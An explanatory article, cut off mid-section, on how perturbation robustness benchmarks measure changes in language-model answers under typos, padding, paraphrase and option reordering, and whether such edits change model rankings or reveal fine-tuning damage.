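# Using perturbation robustness benchmarks to choose models and check fine-tuning

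## What a perturbation robustness benchmark measures

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a large amount of it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that people use to compare these models. Most benchmarks include each question in only one wording. A perturbation robustness benchmark includes several versions of each question, altered in ways that should not change the answer, and measures how much the results change. Each alteration is called a perturbation, which is a controlled change to the prompt, the text given to the model. A perturbation is meaning-preserving if it changes neither the correct answer nor the information needed to reach it.

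Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) give an example in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*. They showed Llama2-chat, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, a passage on calculus and asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. The model wrongly answered yes. They then varied the question's wording and formatting without changing the mathematics. The model correctly answered no when they capitalised the first letter and dropped the question mark, and again when they typed the question in capitals. It answered yes to two rewordings.

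### Kinds of perturbation

The smallest perturbations are changes to characters and words, such as typos, missing apostrophes, random capitals, and words run together or split in two. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a software catalogue of perturbations from IBM Research, includes an example in which a model correctly chose "flexible" as the best description of skin but switched to "brittle" when the question began "Whaft best describeSS". A person can read past these errors, but a model receives its input as tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary, and a misspelt word breaks up into tokens that rarely appeared together in the training text.

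Padding and layout changes don't alter the words of a prompt. A tester may add spaces, quotation marks or blank lines before and after the prompt, double the spaces between words, or replace a list's numbers with dashes. Pasting text from an email or a word processor makes similar changes.

Rewording changes the vocabulary or grammar of a question or its accompanying instruction but keeps the request the same. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, gave models one task as the bare question "Does the passage answer the query?" and as a paragraph of directions. Testers often have another model write the rewordings. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a benchmark that applies perturbations to existing tests, suggest that a model's paraphrase may make a question easier by standardising its language. A small drop in score under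 rewording may therefore be partly due to the model that wrote the paraphrase.

Multiple-choice tests also allow reordering the options. If the right answer moves from B to D and the model still chooses B, it was responding to the position or letter at least as much as to the content.

Perturbations with the same name can differ in strength. By default, Brittlebench gives each word a 50% chance of a typo and adds five characters to each end of a prompt. Another study's "typos" may change only one letter in a sentence. Drops in score under the same label are comparable only if the edits were similar in strength.

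A tester chooses all these variations in advance or draws them at random. In an adversarial test, someone instead searches for an input that makes a particular model fail. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two such methods. TextFooler replaces key words with words of similar meaning until the model errs, and HotFlip uses the model's gradients (which show how its output responds to small changes) to find the words most worth attacking. The two kinds of test differ in how the tester selects the inputs, though the text itself may look identical. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025), a survey, treats noisy input, prompt variation and adversarial attack as separate dimensions but notes that attackers have also used typing errors. Researchers disagree on where to draw the line. Yuan and colleagues discuss PromptBench,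 a suite of prompt attacks, under natural perturbations, while the designers of the SCORE framework described below class it as adversarial.

An adversarial search looks for the inputs that each model handles worst, and its result depends on how long the search runs. Ordinary perturbations test every candidate model on the same prompts. They estimate how well each model will work for careless users, but not how well it will work when a user is trying to make it fail.

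### The models under comparison and the purposes of the test

A pretrained-only model has learned to predict text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions in general. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, often for a narrower job, and the starting model is the model before a given round of fine-tuning. A starting model may be pretrained-only or instruction-tuned, and published terms do not always make clear which. For example, Choi calls the models before tuning "pretrained", which does not by itself show whether they had also been instruction-tuned.

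Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. Choi's inputs were search queries with a passage or a product description, and the output was the single word "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original weights fixed. A team can do SFT with LoRA, because SFT refers to the kind of training examples and LoRA refers to which numbers the training changes. LoRA can still change the model's behaviour, because the added matrices are used in computing every answer.

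Perturbation tests have four uses in this setting:

- Choosing a model. A developer runs several candidates on the same altered prompts, preferably ones that resemble what the application will receive.
- Comparing a model before and after tuning. A team gives the starting model and the tuned model identical prompts and the same scoring protocol, meaning the procedure that turns a model's output or probabilities into a score.
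- Detecting damage. The team looks for questions or abilities that the starting model handled and the tuned model does not, including some outside the new task.
- Reducing the drop. The team changes the training, for example by varying the prompts in it, and tests again on perturbations that the training did not contain.

### Scores, and two models that rank differently

The clean score is a model's score on the unaltered prompts. The performance drop is the clean score minus the score on perturbed prompts, in percentage points, and relative degradation is that drop divided by the clean score. The worst-case score is the lowest score over the tested versions of the prompts. Suppose two models take one test in three versions, with these invented results:

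| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 80 | 76 |
| Score with typos | 70 | 75 |
| Score with rewording | 78 | 74 |
| Mean of the three versions | 76 | 75 |
| Worst-case score | 70 | 74 |
| Performance drop, typos | 10 points | 1 point |
| Performance drop, rewording | 2 points | 2 points |
| Relative degradation, typos | 12.5% | 1.3% |
| Relative degradation, rewording | 2.5% | 2.6% |
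| Standard deviation of the three scores | 5.3 | 1.0 |

Model A has the higher mean score, but Model B has the higher worst-case score. A's lead in the mean depends on giving the clean version a third of the weight. If we average only the two perturbed versions, B leads by 74.5 to 74. A developer who knows the traffic can weight the scores to match it, which is better than using either average. If prompts arrive either clean or with typos, and a share *t* of them have typos, A scores 80 − 10*t* and B scores 76 − *t*. These scores are equal at *t* = 4/9, so A is the better choice until about 44% of prompts contain typos of the tested strength.

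The standard deviations use the sample formula. A's three scores lie 4, −6 and 2 points from their mean. The squares of these differences add up to 56, and dividing by two (one less than the number of scores) and taking the square root gives 5.3. Dividing by three would give 4.3 for A and 0.8 for B, so a study should state its formula. Choi applies the sample formula to scores under differently worded instructions and calls the result instruction sensitivity. A standard deviation does not measure the level of performance, since a model that scored 25 on every version would have a standard deviation of zero.

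The drop has a similar weakness when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, so checking for damage requires both the clean score and the score with typos. If fine-tuning raises the clean score from 80 to 86 and leaves the score with typos at 70, the drop grows from 10 points to 16, even though the model does no worse on either version. If the clean score instead falls from 80 to 70 and the score with typos falls from 70 to 68, the drop shrinks to 2 points, even though the model does worse on both.

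### What equal scores can hide

Scores also hide changes on individual questions. If a model scores 80% on both the clean and the perturbed prompts, anywhere from 0% to 40% of the questions may have changed between right and wrong. None changed if the model missed the same questions both times. The figure is 40% if it missed entirely different questions, because 20% went from right to wrong and another 20% from wrong to right.

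A study of models that write checks for circuit designs, *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), has formulas for this. Let *N* be the number of items, *B* the number correct before the perturbation, *L* the number that go from correct to wrong and *G* the number that go from wrong to correct. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{G-L}{N}, \qquad \text{invariance failure} = \frac{L}{B}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{L+G}{N}.$$

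In the extreme case above, with 100 questions, *B* is 80 and *L* and *G* are both 20. Accuracy does not change, the flip rate is 40%, and the model has lost a quarter of the answers it used to get right. That last figure may matter most to a team checking a fine-tuned model, because users notice when something that worked stops working, and gains elsewhere do not make up for it.

Tran tested models on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. Swapping easily confused words, such as "off" for "of", changed each model's overall score very little, but it changed around fifty of each model's answers.

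Output consistency is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer to every tested version, whether or not that answer is correct. A related measure in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) treats an answer as fluctuating if even one reordering of the options changes it. All-or-nothing measures like these get stricter as more versions are tested. A question's answer can change only if the model gets at least one version wrong, so with *K* versions and an average accuracy *a*, the share of questions with changing answers can be at most *K*(1 − *a*), capped at 100%. At 80% accuracy, the limit is 40% with two versions and 100% with five. Accuracy therefore limits how inconsistent a model can look, as *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) points out for reordered options. Consistency figures from tests with different numbers of versions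 are also not directly comparable.

Some of the changes in a model's answers may have nothing to do with the perturbation. Many models choose partly at random among likely continuations, so they can answer the same prompt differently when asked again. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* controls for this by repeating the prompt unchanged. For the closed models in its comparison (those available only through their makers' services), reordering the options changed answers about as often as repeating the original order did. The excess over repetition was statistically distinguishable from zero for only one of them, gpt-6-luna. Without the repeated run, a tester would have attributed all of the changes to option order.

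### An effect size for changes in both directions

Ackerman and colleagues wanted a measure that would handle both answers that become wrong when a question is perturbed and answers that become right. Relative degradation treats the two unequally when computed question by question. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a loss of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a gain of 700%. If the model got the original question wrong and some variants right, the calculation divides by zero, so evaluators leave the question out and the average misses those improvements.

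Their substitute is Cohen's *h*, a standard statistic for the difference between two proportions. For one question, let *o* be the score on the original wording and *p* the mean score over its perturbed versions, both between 0 and 1. Then

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} \; - \; 2\arcsin\sqrt{o}, \qquad \tilde{h} = \frac{h}{\pi}.$$

The normalised value runs from −1 to 1 and is negative for a loss. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives −0.5, and the reverse gives +0.5. The tester computes the value for each question, then averages the signed values to find the net change and the absolute values to include changes that would otherwise cancel out.

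A raw difference *p* − *o* is also symmetrical and never undefined, so the arcsine measure's advantage over it is narrower. The arcsine gives more weight to changes near 0 and 1, where a given gap is easier to tell from chance. For example, a fall from 1.0 to 0.8 has a size of 0.295, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 has a size of only 0.141. By convention, values on the normalised scale from 0.003 to 0.064 count as very small, up to 0.159 as small, up to 0.255 as medium and up to 0.382 as large. These bands are statisticians' rules of thumb and don't account for how serious a wrong answer is in a given application.

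If each question has only one perturbed version and answers are marked right or wrong, the formula adds nothing to the raw figures. Each question scores −1, 0 or 1, so the signed average equals the change in accuracy and the unsigned average equals the flip rate. In the 80% example, the signed average would be 0 and the unsigned average could be as high as 0.40. The weighting starts to matter when each question has several variants.

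Ackerman and colleagues applied the measure to seven models, none newer than 2024, on three datasets covering factual questions, reading comprehension and abusive-language detection. The signed averages were nearly all very small, while most of the unsigned ones fell in the "small" band. For instance, the accuracy of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters fell from 37% to 33% on the factual questions, with a signed value of −0.04 and an unsigned value of 0.15. By the unsigned measure, rewording changed that model's answers more than superficial edits did on all three datasets. On the factual questions, though, superficial edits lowered its accuracy more (to 32%, compared with 34% after rewording). Which kind of perturbation is worse can therefore depend on whether one cares about changed answers or lost accuracy.

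### SCORE: varying prompts, sampling and option order

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, tests models on the same questions while varying three things separately. First, each model answers the questions under ten different prompts. Next, it answers them under one fixed prompt with five random seeds, at a temperature of 0.7, which lets chance influence the output. Finally, the test rearranges the multiple-choice options so that the right answer is always A, then always B, and so on. The paper covers nine open instruction-tuned models on two multiple-choice collections, MMLU-Pro and AGIEval, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. It reports the range of accuracy as well as the mean.

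Changing only the order of the answer options moved Llama 3.1 405B's score on MMLU-Pro between 70.5% and 75.3%, and Llama 3.1 70B's between 63.7% and 69.9%. Testing each model once, on a different order, could have shown a gap of anywhere from 0.6 to 11.6 points. The larger model still comes out ahead because the ranges do not overlap, but a single run of each model does not establish the size of its advantage, which a buyer weighs against its higher running costs.

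SCORE's consistency rate is more lenient than output consistency as defined above, because it counts the share of pairs of answers that agree. If nine of ten answers match and one differs, 36 of the 45 pairs agree and the rate is 80%, though the question fails an all-or-nothing test. Llama 3.1 405B had a consistency rate of 83.3% across random seeds on MMLU-Pro, but gave identical answers under all five seeds on only 73.4% of the questions.

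Stability under one kind of variation did not carry over to another. Qwen-2 7B, the smallest model in the set, had the highest consistency across seeds on MMLU-Pro, at 92.5%, but its accuracy was only 44.6%, so it often repeated wrong answers. Across the ten prompt wordings, its consistency fell to 49.1%.

The ten prompts differ in more than wording, which makes such figures harder to interpret. Some encourage the model to reason step by step. One requires a single-letter reply, which does not change the correct answer but discourages the model from writing out its reasoning. This prompt lowered accuracy so sharply for every model on the multiple-choice sets that Nalbandyan and colleagues excluded it from further analysis.

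### Checking that the meaning survived

Every score described so far is valid only if the altered question still has its original answer. If it doesn't, a model that responds sensibly to the new question is marked wrong. Romanou and colleagues found a few such cases in Brittlebench. Splitting a phrase like "greater than" can alter the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities ambiguous.

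They tested for this by checking whether each altered question kept its expected answer and the information needed to reach it. A GPT-5 judge examined 2,400 altered questions, covering the four word-level edits most likely to do harm, and found that about 99.8% passed, with five failures. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched the judge's in 94% of cases. A failure rate this low could account for only about a fifth of a point of any average drop. But all five failures came from two benchmarks and two kinds of edit. With 100 samples for each combination of benchmark and edit, the failure rate averages at least 1.25% across the affected combinations, which is enough to matter when two models differ by a point.

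Each research group writes its own code for edits such as "typos" or "extra spaces", so nobody can be sure that two studies made the same edit. Tran's *perturber* addresses this problem with fixed definitions for 68 perturbations in 11 families. The families include character and word edits, padding, formatting, model-written paraphrases and rearranged data schemas, and one is a control that returns the text unchanged. Except for edits that use a language model, the same text, settings and random seed always produce the same output. Tran marks eight of the 68 as out of scope for robustness tests, including edits that insert hidden instructions into the prompt.

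To check the edits, Tran had Llama 3.3 70B judge whether the original and altered texts in 313 pairs had the same meaning, and measured the edit distance between them, a count of character changes adjusted for length. The distance guards against the judge approving pairs merely because they are almost identical. Formatting, normalisation (such as curly for straight quotation marks) and padding passed every time. Word-level edits passed 74% of the time, the in-scope perturbations averaged 67%, and those outside the scope averaged 15%. The checks also caught two defects in the code that makes the perturbations, which Tran had missed despite specifying the catalogue carefully. Tran corrected them, but the paper does not describe them, so their effect on a model's score is unknown.

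The evidence for the catalogue is limited. The texts behind those 313 pairs come from only six inputs, and Tran presents the figures as a demonstration of the method. The judge can also be wrong. One of the paper's examples of preserved meaning changes "What is the capital of France" to a question that begins "Why did the capital of France". The printed example is cut off there, but such a question is unlikely to have "Paris" as its answer.

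Tran's 74% for word-level edits and the 99.8% from Romanou and colleagues don't show that one set of typos is far more destructive than the other, because the two judges checked different things. Tran's judge compared the meaning of two texts, while the Brittlebench judge decided whether a particular answer was still right. An opening line about how eager the user is to know, for example, changes the message but not the correct answer. The Brittlebench criterion is the relevant one for a benchmark that scores answers. A team that perturbs its own test questions can apply it by reading a sample of the altered questions against the answer key before running any model on them.

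## Brittlebench: whether perturbations change the ranking of models

Typos may lower every candidate's score, but they affect the choice between candidates only if they lower some scores more than others. Before Brittlebench, *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024) called for testing models on several prompts, and *When Benchmarks Are Targets* (Alzahrani et al., 2024) examined how sensitive public rankings of language models are. Brittlebench (Romanou et al.) reports that a single perturbation changed the order of six models in 63% of cases. How much that should worry a buyer depends on how large the changes were and how many would have happened by chance.

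### The questions, the models and the edits

The study uses six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MathQA (mathematical word problems), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and GPQA (graduate-level science). It ranks six open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, and Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 32 billion. It also tests two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting). It includes no later frontier model, so its figures may not describe the models now on sale.

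There are fifteen perturbations in four groups:

- Six word-level edits: typos, split words, merged words, deleted stopwords (such as "of" and "to"), spaces around punctuation, and random runs of spaces.
- Three kinds of padding around the prompt: quotation marks, spaces and blank lines.
- Three additions of context: a persona, an emotional appeal and an explanatory restatement.
- Three paraphrases by GPT-4o: one changes vocabulary, one changes grammar and one has no set rule.

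Besides using the GPT-5 judge described above, the team took several steps to check that the altered questions kept their meaning. Their typo code does not change equations. They also converted the original and altered questions into vectors with an embedding model, which places similar texts close together, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.962 (1 means the same direction). This is weak evidence, since two questions with similar vectors can have different answers. The vector check excluded the paraphrases, which human annotators and a GPT-4o judge checked instead. GPT-4o was therefore judging paraphrases it had written.

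Brittlebench scored open-weight models by comparing the probabilities they assign to the answer options, but required commercial models to reply with a letter. Scores for the two kinds of model are therefore not reliably comparable. For example, Qwen3 32B has a higher clean score than Claude Opus 4.5 in the results below, but this is little evidence that it is more capable.

### How far the scores fell

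The table gives clean scores averaged over the six benchmarks, and performance drops in percentage points, for prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Clean score | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
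| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

Each group's figure is the largest drop among the edits in that group. For Llama 3.3 70B, the six word-level edits lowered the score by 7.49, 6.99, 5.49, 2.38, 0.56 and −0.05 points. The average drop is 3.81, but the table shows 7.49. The largest drop tends to grow with the number of edits tried, even if none of them is harmful. If random error gave each score a standard deviation of one point, the largest of three drops would average about 0.85 points and the largest of six about 1.27. Reporting the largest drop therefore slightly exaggerates the harm from word-level edits compared with the other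 groups. For the same model, a team that tries forty edits will also probably report a larger drop than one that tries fifteen.

Taking the maximum also hides gains. All three paraphrases raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 1.8 to 3.2 points, but its entry for that group is zero.

GPT-5's results look odd. It lost between 4.0 and 5.7 points under each of the six context and paraphrase edits, although these ranged from adding a persona to changing the grammar, and less than a point under any kind of padding. The edits may have caused these drops, but so might something else the six runs had in common, such as a setting. Repeating the clean prompts alongside them would have helped distinguish the two explanations. The uncertainty is large in any case. When the team resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's word-level drop ran from 4.1 to 17.2 points, and Claude's from 4.2 to 10.1,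 so it is unclear which model copes better with careless typing.

The other odd row is Llama 3.1 8B. Quotation marks around the prompt cut its score from 43.5% to 21.9%, about what guessing would score. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the quotation marks left it at 10.7%, well below guessing. Scoring by comparing the options' probabilities always produces a choice, so a score that low is hard to explain unless the model had to write its answer in an expected form and often failed to. Part of the 21.6-point drop, the largest in the table, may be a formatting failure. Such a failure matters to a developer whose software has to read the reply, but it doesn't show that the model got worse at answering the questions themselves.

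Stronger edits generally lowered scores more. The scores of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B fell fairly steadily with more typos and more sharply with extra quotation marks, while extra spaces and blank lines had small, irregular effects. Pairs of edits could be much more harmful than single edits. On MMLU, some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45 points, and the order of the edits affected the result. This case study covered one model on one benchmark. Still, real messages often have several faults at once, so testing edits one at a time may understate the loss in accuracy.

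Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before answering, helped only a little. Romanou and colleagues tried it on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted stopwords and extra spaces. Accuracy fell from 92.00% to 89.21% without it and from 93.02% to 90.64% with it, so the drop shrank from 2.79 points to 2.38. (These scores are higher than Claude's in the table because this analysis leaves out questions where the team's software could not extract an answer.) The reduction in the drop is statistically significant, but the perturbations still raised the error rate by about a third either way, because reasoning reduced errors on clean and perturbed questions in about the same proportion.

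The team suggests that reasoning protects a model when the perturbation leaves the reasoning intact. In support, they report that a GPT-5 judge rated the reasoning slightly lower on perturbed questions, and higher when the final answer was right. But the judge's instructions included the correct answer, which could explain some of the link between higher ratings and right answers.

### How often the order changed

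To measure changes in ranking, Romanou and colleagues ordered the six open-weight models on each task before and after each perturbation. They then compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If *n* is the number of models and *dᵢ* is the number of places model *i* moves, then, without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

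If two adjacent models in a ranking of six swap places, each moves by one rank, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. This swap counts as a changed ranking in the 63% figure, just as a complete reversal would.

The average correlations for individual perturbations range from 0.63 to 0.97. The highest, 0.967, is for split words in prompts with worked examples. If the only changes were single swaps of adjacent models, that average would mean one swap in 57% of the rankings and none in the rest. The paper reports that even the mildest edits changed the order on roughly half the tasks, so nearly all of those changes must have been single swaps. The lowest average is for blank lines in prompts without worked examples. For comparison, the correlation is 0.66 when one model falls three places and the others keep their order. A change of that size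 could easily change which model someone buys.

The ranking changes much less when scores are averaged over all six benchmarks. Without worked examples in the prompt, six of the fifteen perturbations change the order of the averages, each time by swapping two adjacent models. In four of those six, the two are Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.3 led by 1.7 points on clean prompts and trailed by 1.0 to 2.3 points after rewording or restatement. A buyer would have had little reason to prefer one over the other on the clean scores anyway.

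Some of these swaps would happen by chance. Suppose two models each have fifty answers out of 1,172 that switch between right and wrong, with both directions equally likely. That is about as many as changed in Tran's test on ARC-Challenge. The gap between the models then shifts with a standard deviation of √(50 + 50) = 10 questions, or 0.85 points, so a model that led by ten questions would lose its lead about one time in six. A ranking of six models has five neighbouring pairs. If every pair were that close, and we treat the pairs as independent, at least one would swap about 58% of the time, even if no model were more fragile than another.

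The actual gaps between the average clean scores are wider, from 1.7 to 21 points, so chance would produce fewer swaps than this. But the 63% comes from individual tasks, which can have narrower gaps and may have only a few hundred questions. Brittlebench ran each version once, so the share due to chance still has to be estimated. One way is to apply the same typo setting twice with different random seeds and count how often the order differs between runs.

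The clean ranking also changed between versions of the paper, which is a larger problem. An earlier version gave Qwen3 32B an average of 54.8%, behind both 70-billion-parameter Llama models. In the revised version it scores 81.5%, and all three Qwen3 models rank above every Llama. The correlation between the two clean rankings is 0.14, far lower than the average for any perturbation. The models and benchmarks were the same, so the team presumably ran or scored them differently. A buyer should therefore settle the scoring protocol before considering the effect of typos.

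The revision also makes the correlations harder to trust. Blank lines have the lowest correlation, yet in the revised scores the Qwen3 models lose at most 2 points when blank lines are added, and the order of the averages stays the same. In the earlier scores, those models lost 7 to 12 points. Four of the five gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were also 2.2 points or less in the earlier scores, so chance could more easily change the order. The correlations and the 63% may therefore come from the earlier scores.

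A few reversals are too large to be due to chance. Qwen3 8B beat Qwen3 4B by 2.8 points on clean prompts but trailed it by 6.5 when the prompt was in quotation marks, and by 18.7 when the quoted prompt also came with worked examples. A developer whose software puts user messages in quotation marks would do better with the smaller model, or could remove the marks and keep the larger one.

The team also ran two tests in which the model writes out a solution. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3 32B led Llama 3.3 70B by 65.1% to 53.8% on clean prompts, but Llama led by 55.1% to 41.5% when scores were averaged over the perturbations. Most of the reversal came from padding, which cut Qwen's score to 20.5%. Added context, such as a persona or an emotional appeal, raised Llama's score to 65.6%. Such context doesn't make arithmetic easier, so the clean prompt had probably understated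 what Llama could do. On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level edits reduced both models' scores to below 2% because the models copied broken words such as "numbe r" into their code, which then didn't run. Llama stayed ahead on HumanEval.

### Stable rankings under paraphrase

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, two of which (MMLU and ARC) Brittlebench also uses. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question. They then built 1,000 tests, randomly choosing either the original wording or one of the paraphrases for each question, and ranked the models by their median scores.

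Scores mostly fell on the mixed tests, but the ranking of models hardly changed. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on the mixed tests, five scored about the same and one scored lower. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order, was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

The two studies' findings conflict less than their summaries suggest. Thirty-four models form 561 pairs, and a tau of 0.9 allows 28 of them to reverse. The standard behind the 63% figure would count that ranking as changed. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of six reverses one of 15 pairs and gives a tau of 0.87, which would be below the values that Lunardi and colleagues describe as stable.

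Lunardi and colleagues' design also favoured stable rankings. Average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, so most pairs of models were too far apart to swap places. Taking the median of 1,000 mixed tests also reduces the effect of any one wording, whereas Brittlebench ranks models under one perturbation at a time. Paraphrases changed rankings relatively little in Brittlebench too, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 without worked examples. Lunardi and colleagues did not test padding, which produced the lowest correlations in Brittlebench.

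At the bottom of their ranking, six models have almost identical scores on every benchmark, as they would if each model always chose the same option. Paraphrasing the questions would not change such a model's answers or its place in the ranking. This may also explain why accuracy and consistency were negatively correlated among the smaller models (−0.51) but positively correlated among the larger ones (0.79). The five best models were within four points of one another, and a high tau for the whole list is weak evidence that those five would keep their order.

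Nobody checked the paraphrases by hand. Lunardi and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the paraphrases kept their meaning: the more they included, the fewer questions received a single consistent answer. But this would also happen with bad paraphrases, because adding a version can never make a set of answers more consistent. Faulty questions could therefore account for some of the fall in scores. They are less of a threat to the finding about the ranking of models, since a question that no longer matches its answer key tends to lower every model's score.

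Clean scores are usually enough to make a first shortlist from models of very different strength. When the finalists are only a few points apart, neither study supports relying on their ranking by clean score, so the developer needs to test them on the perturbations expected in the application.

### Why the brittleness share cannot rank candidates

Romanou and colleagues propose another measure, the fraction of the variation in a model's results that comes from perturbations. They mark each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, with one row per question and one column per version. Let *pᵢ* be the share of versions of question *i* that the model gets right, *p̄* the average over all *N* questions, and *V* the total variance of the marks. Then

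$$V = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{differences between questions}} \; + \; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{changes within a question}}.$$

The first part is large when some questions are consistently easy for the model and others consistently hard. The second is large when the same question is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The brittleness share is the second part divided by the total. An invented example with three questions and four versions shows how it works:

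| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Share right | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Half of the twelve marks are 1, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The questions' shares of correct answers differ from their mean by 0.5, −0.5 and 0, so the variance between questions is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or 0.167. The average variance within a question is 0.25/3, or 0.083. The two parts add up to 0.25, and the brittleness share is the within-question part divided by the total, or one third.

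Suppose a model always answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other right half the time. The variance within questions is only 0.25/100 = 0.0025. The average mark is 0.995, so the total variance is also tiny, at 0.995 × 0.005 = 0.004975, and the brittleness share is 50.3%. By this measure, the nearly perfect model is more brittle than the model whose answers varied on one question in three.

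More generally, if a model gets a fraction *q* of questions right half the time and all the others right every time, its share is 1/(2 − *q*). As the unstable questions become rarer, this approaches 50% instead of zero. If the 99 steady questions were split about evenly between always right and always wrong, the single unstable question would give a share of about 1%. The share therefore depends heavily on how many questions a model consistently gets wrong, and choosing the candidate with the lowest share could mean choosing the one with the most consistent errors.

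In the paper's results, perturbations account for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. A model can have a share of one half with very few unstable questions or with a great many. The variance within questions, before it is divided by the total, is a better basis for comparison. It is 0.083 for the first model above and 0.0025 for the second. This measure also depends on which perturbations the tester chose, and it misses changes from one wrong answer to another. Romanou and colleagues conclude that robustness cannot be inferred from average performance, a claim that the IBM study discussed later tests.

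Brittlebench also calculates the share for each benchmark, and it exceeds half for MMLU and GPQA. The paper attributes this to models having reached similar levels of competence, which leaves wording as the main remaining difference. Guessing is another possible reason on questions as hard as GPQA's. A model that is guessing may change its answer after any edit, which raises the variance within questions without showing that the model has mastered the subject.

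*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) suggests three scores that are easier to use when choosing a model. Strict accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right in every version, expected accuracy is the average over versions, and "any" accuracy is the share it gets right in at least one version. In the three-question example these are 33%, 50% and 67%. For the model with one unstable question in a hundred they are 99%, 99.5% and 100%. All three scores rank the better model first. The gap between strict and "any" accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others, which is 33% for the first model and 1% for the second.

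## The ServiceNow benchmark: choosing a model for a particular application

The ranking changes in Brittlebench come mostly from multiple-choice exams, but a company building a support assistant needs a model that can summarize text, answer questions from documents and copy details into forms. Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on tasks like these in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*. The team is from ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT support and other company services. The benchmark's main score measures how consistent a model's answers are, so a buyer has to check their quality separately.

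### Four tasks and five groups of changes

The models summarised support cases, summarised chats between users and support agents, answered questions from supplied documents, and extracted details such as a software version or an error message into named fields. All the material grew out of 420 IT problems, such as a proxy that stops files from syncing. The team altered the prompts in five ways:

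- General edits change spacing, spelling, punctuation, capitals, wording or tone.
- Positional changes move parts of the prompt, such as the case text or the output instructions, or reorder documents and lists.
- Format changes ask for the answer in JSON, YAML, XML, HTML or Markdown instead of free text. Software often needs one of these layouts to read a reply.
- Multilingual changes translate the prompt and ask for an answer in the same language.
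- Cross-lingual changes keep the instructions in English, supply the material in one language and ask for the answer in another.

Unlike the edits described so far, format and language changes alter the form of the correct reply, though not the information in it.

### The score and the identical-prompt baseline

A language model acting as judge compares each answer to an altered prompt with the answer to the original. It gives 3 if the content is the same and 2 or 1 if it differs. The content delta is the share of pairs rated below 3. For those pairs only, the evaluators compare the quality of the two answers. Summaries get ratings for faithfulness (making no unsupported claims) and completeness, and extracted details are checked against a list of correct ones. The quality delta is the share of these pairs in which any quality measure changed. Then

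$$\text{score} = 1 - (\text{content delta} \times \text{quality delta}).$$

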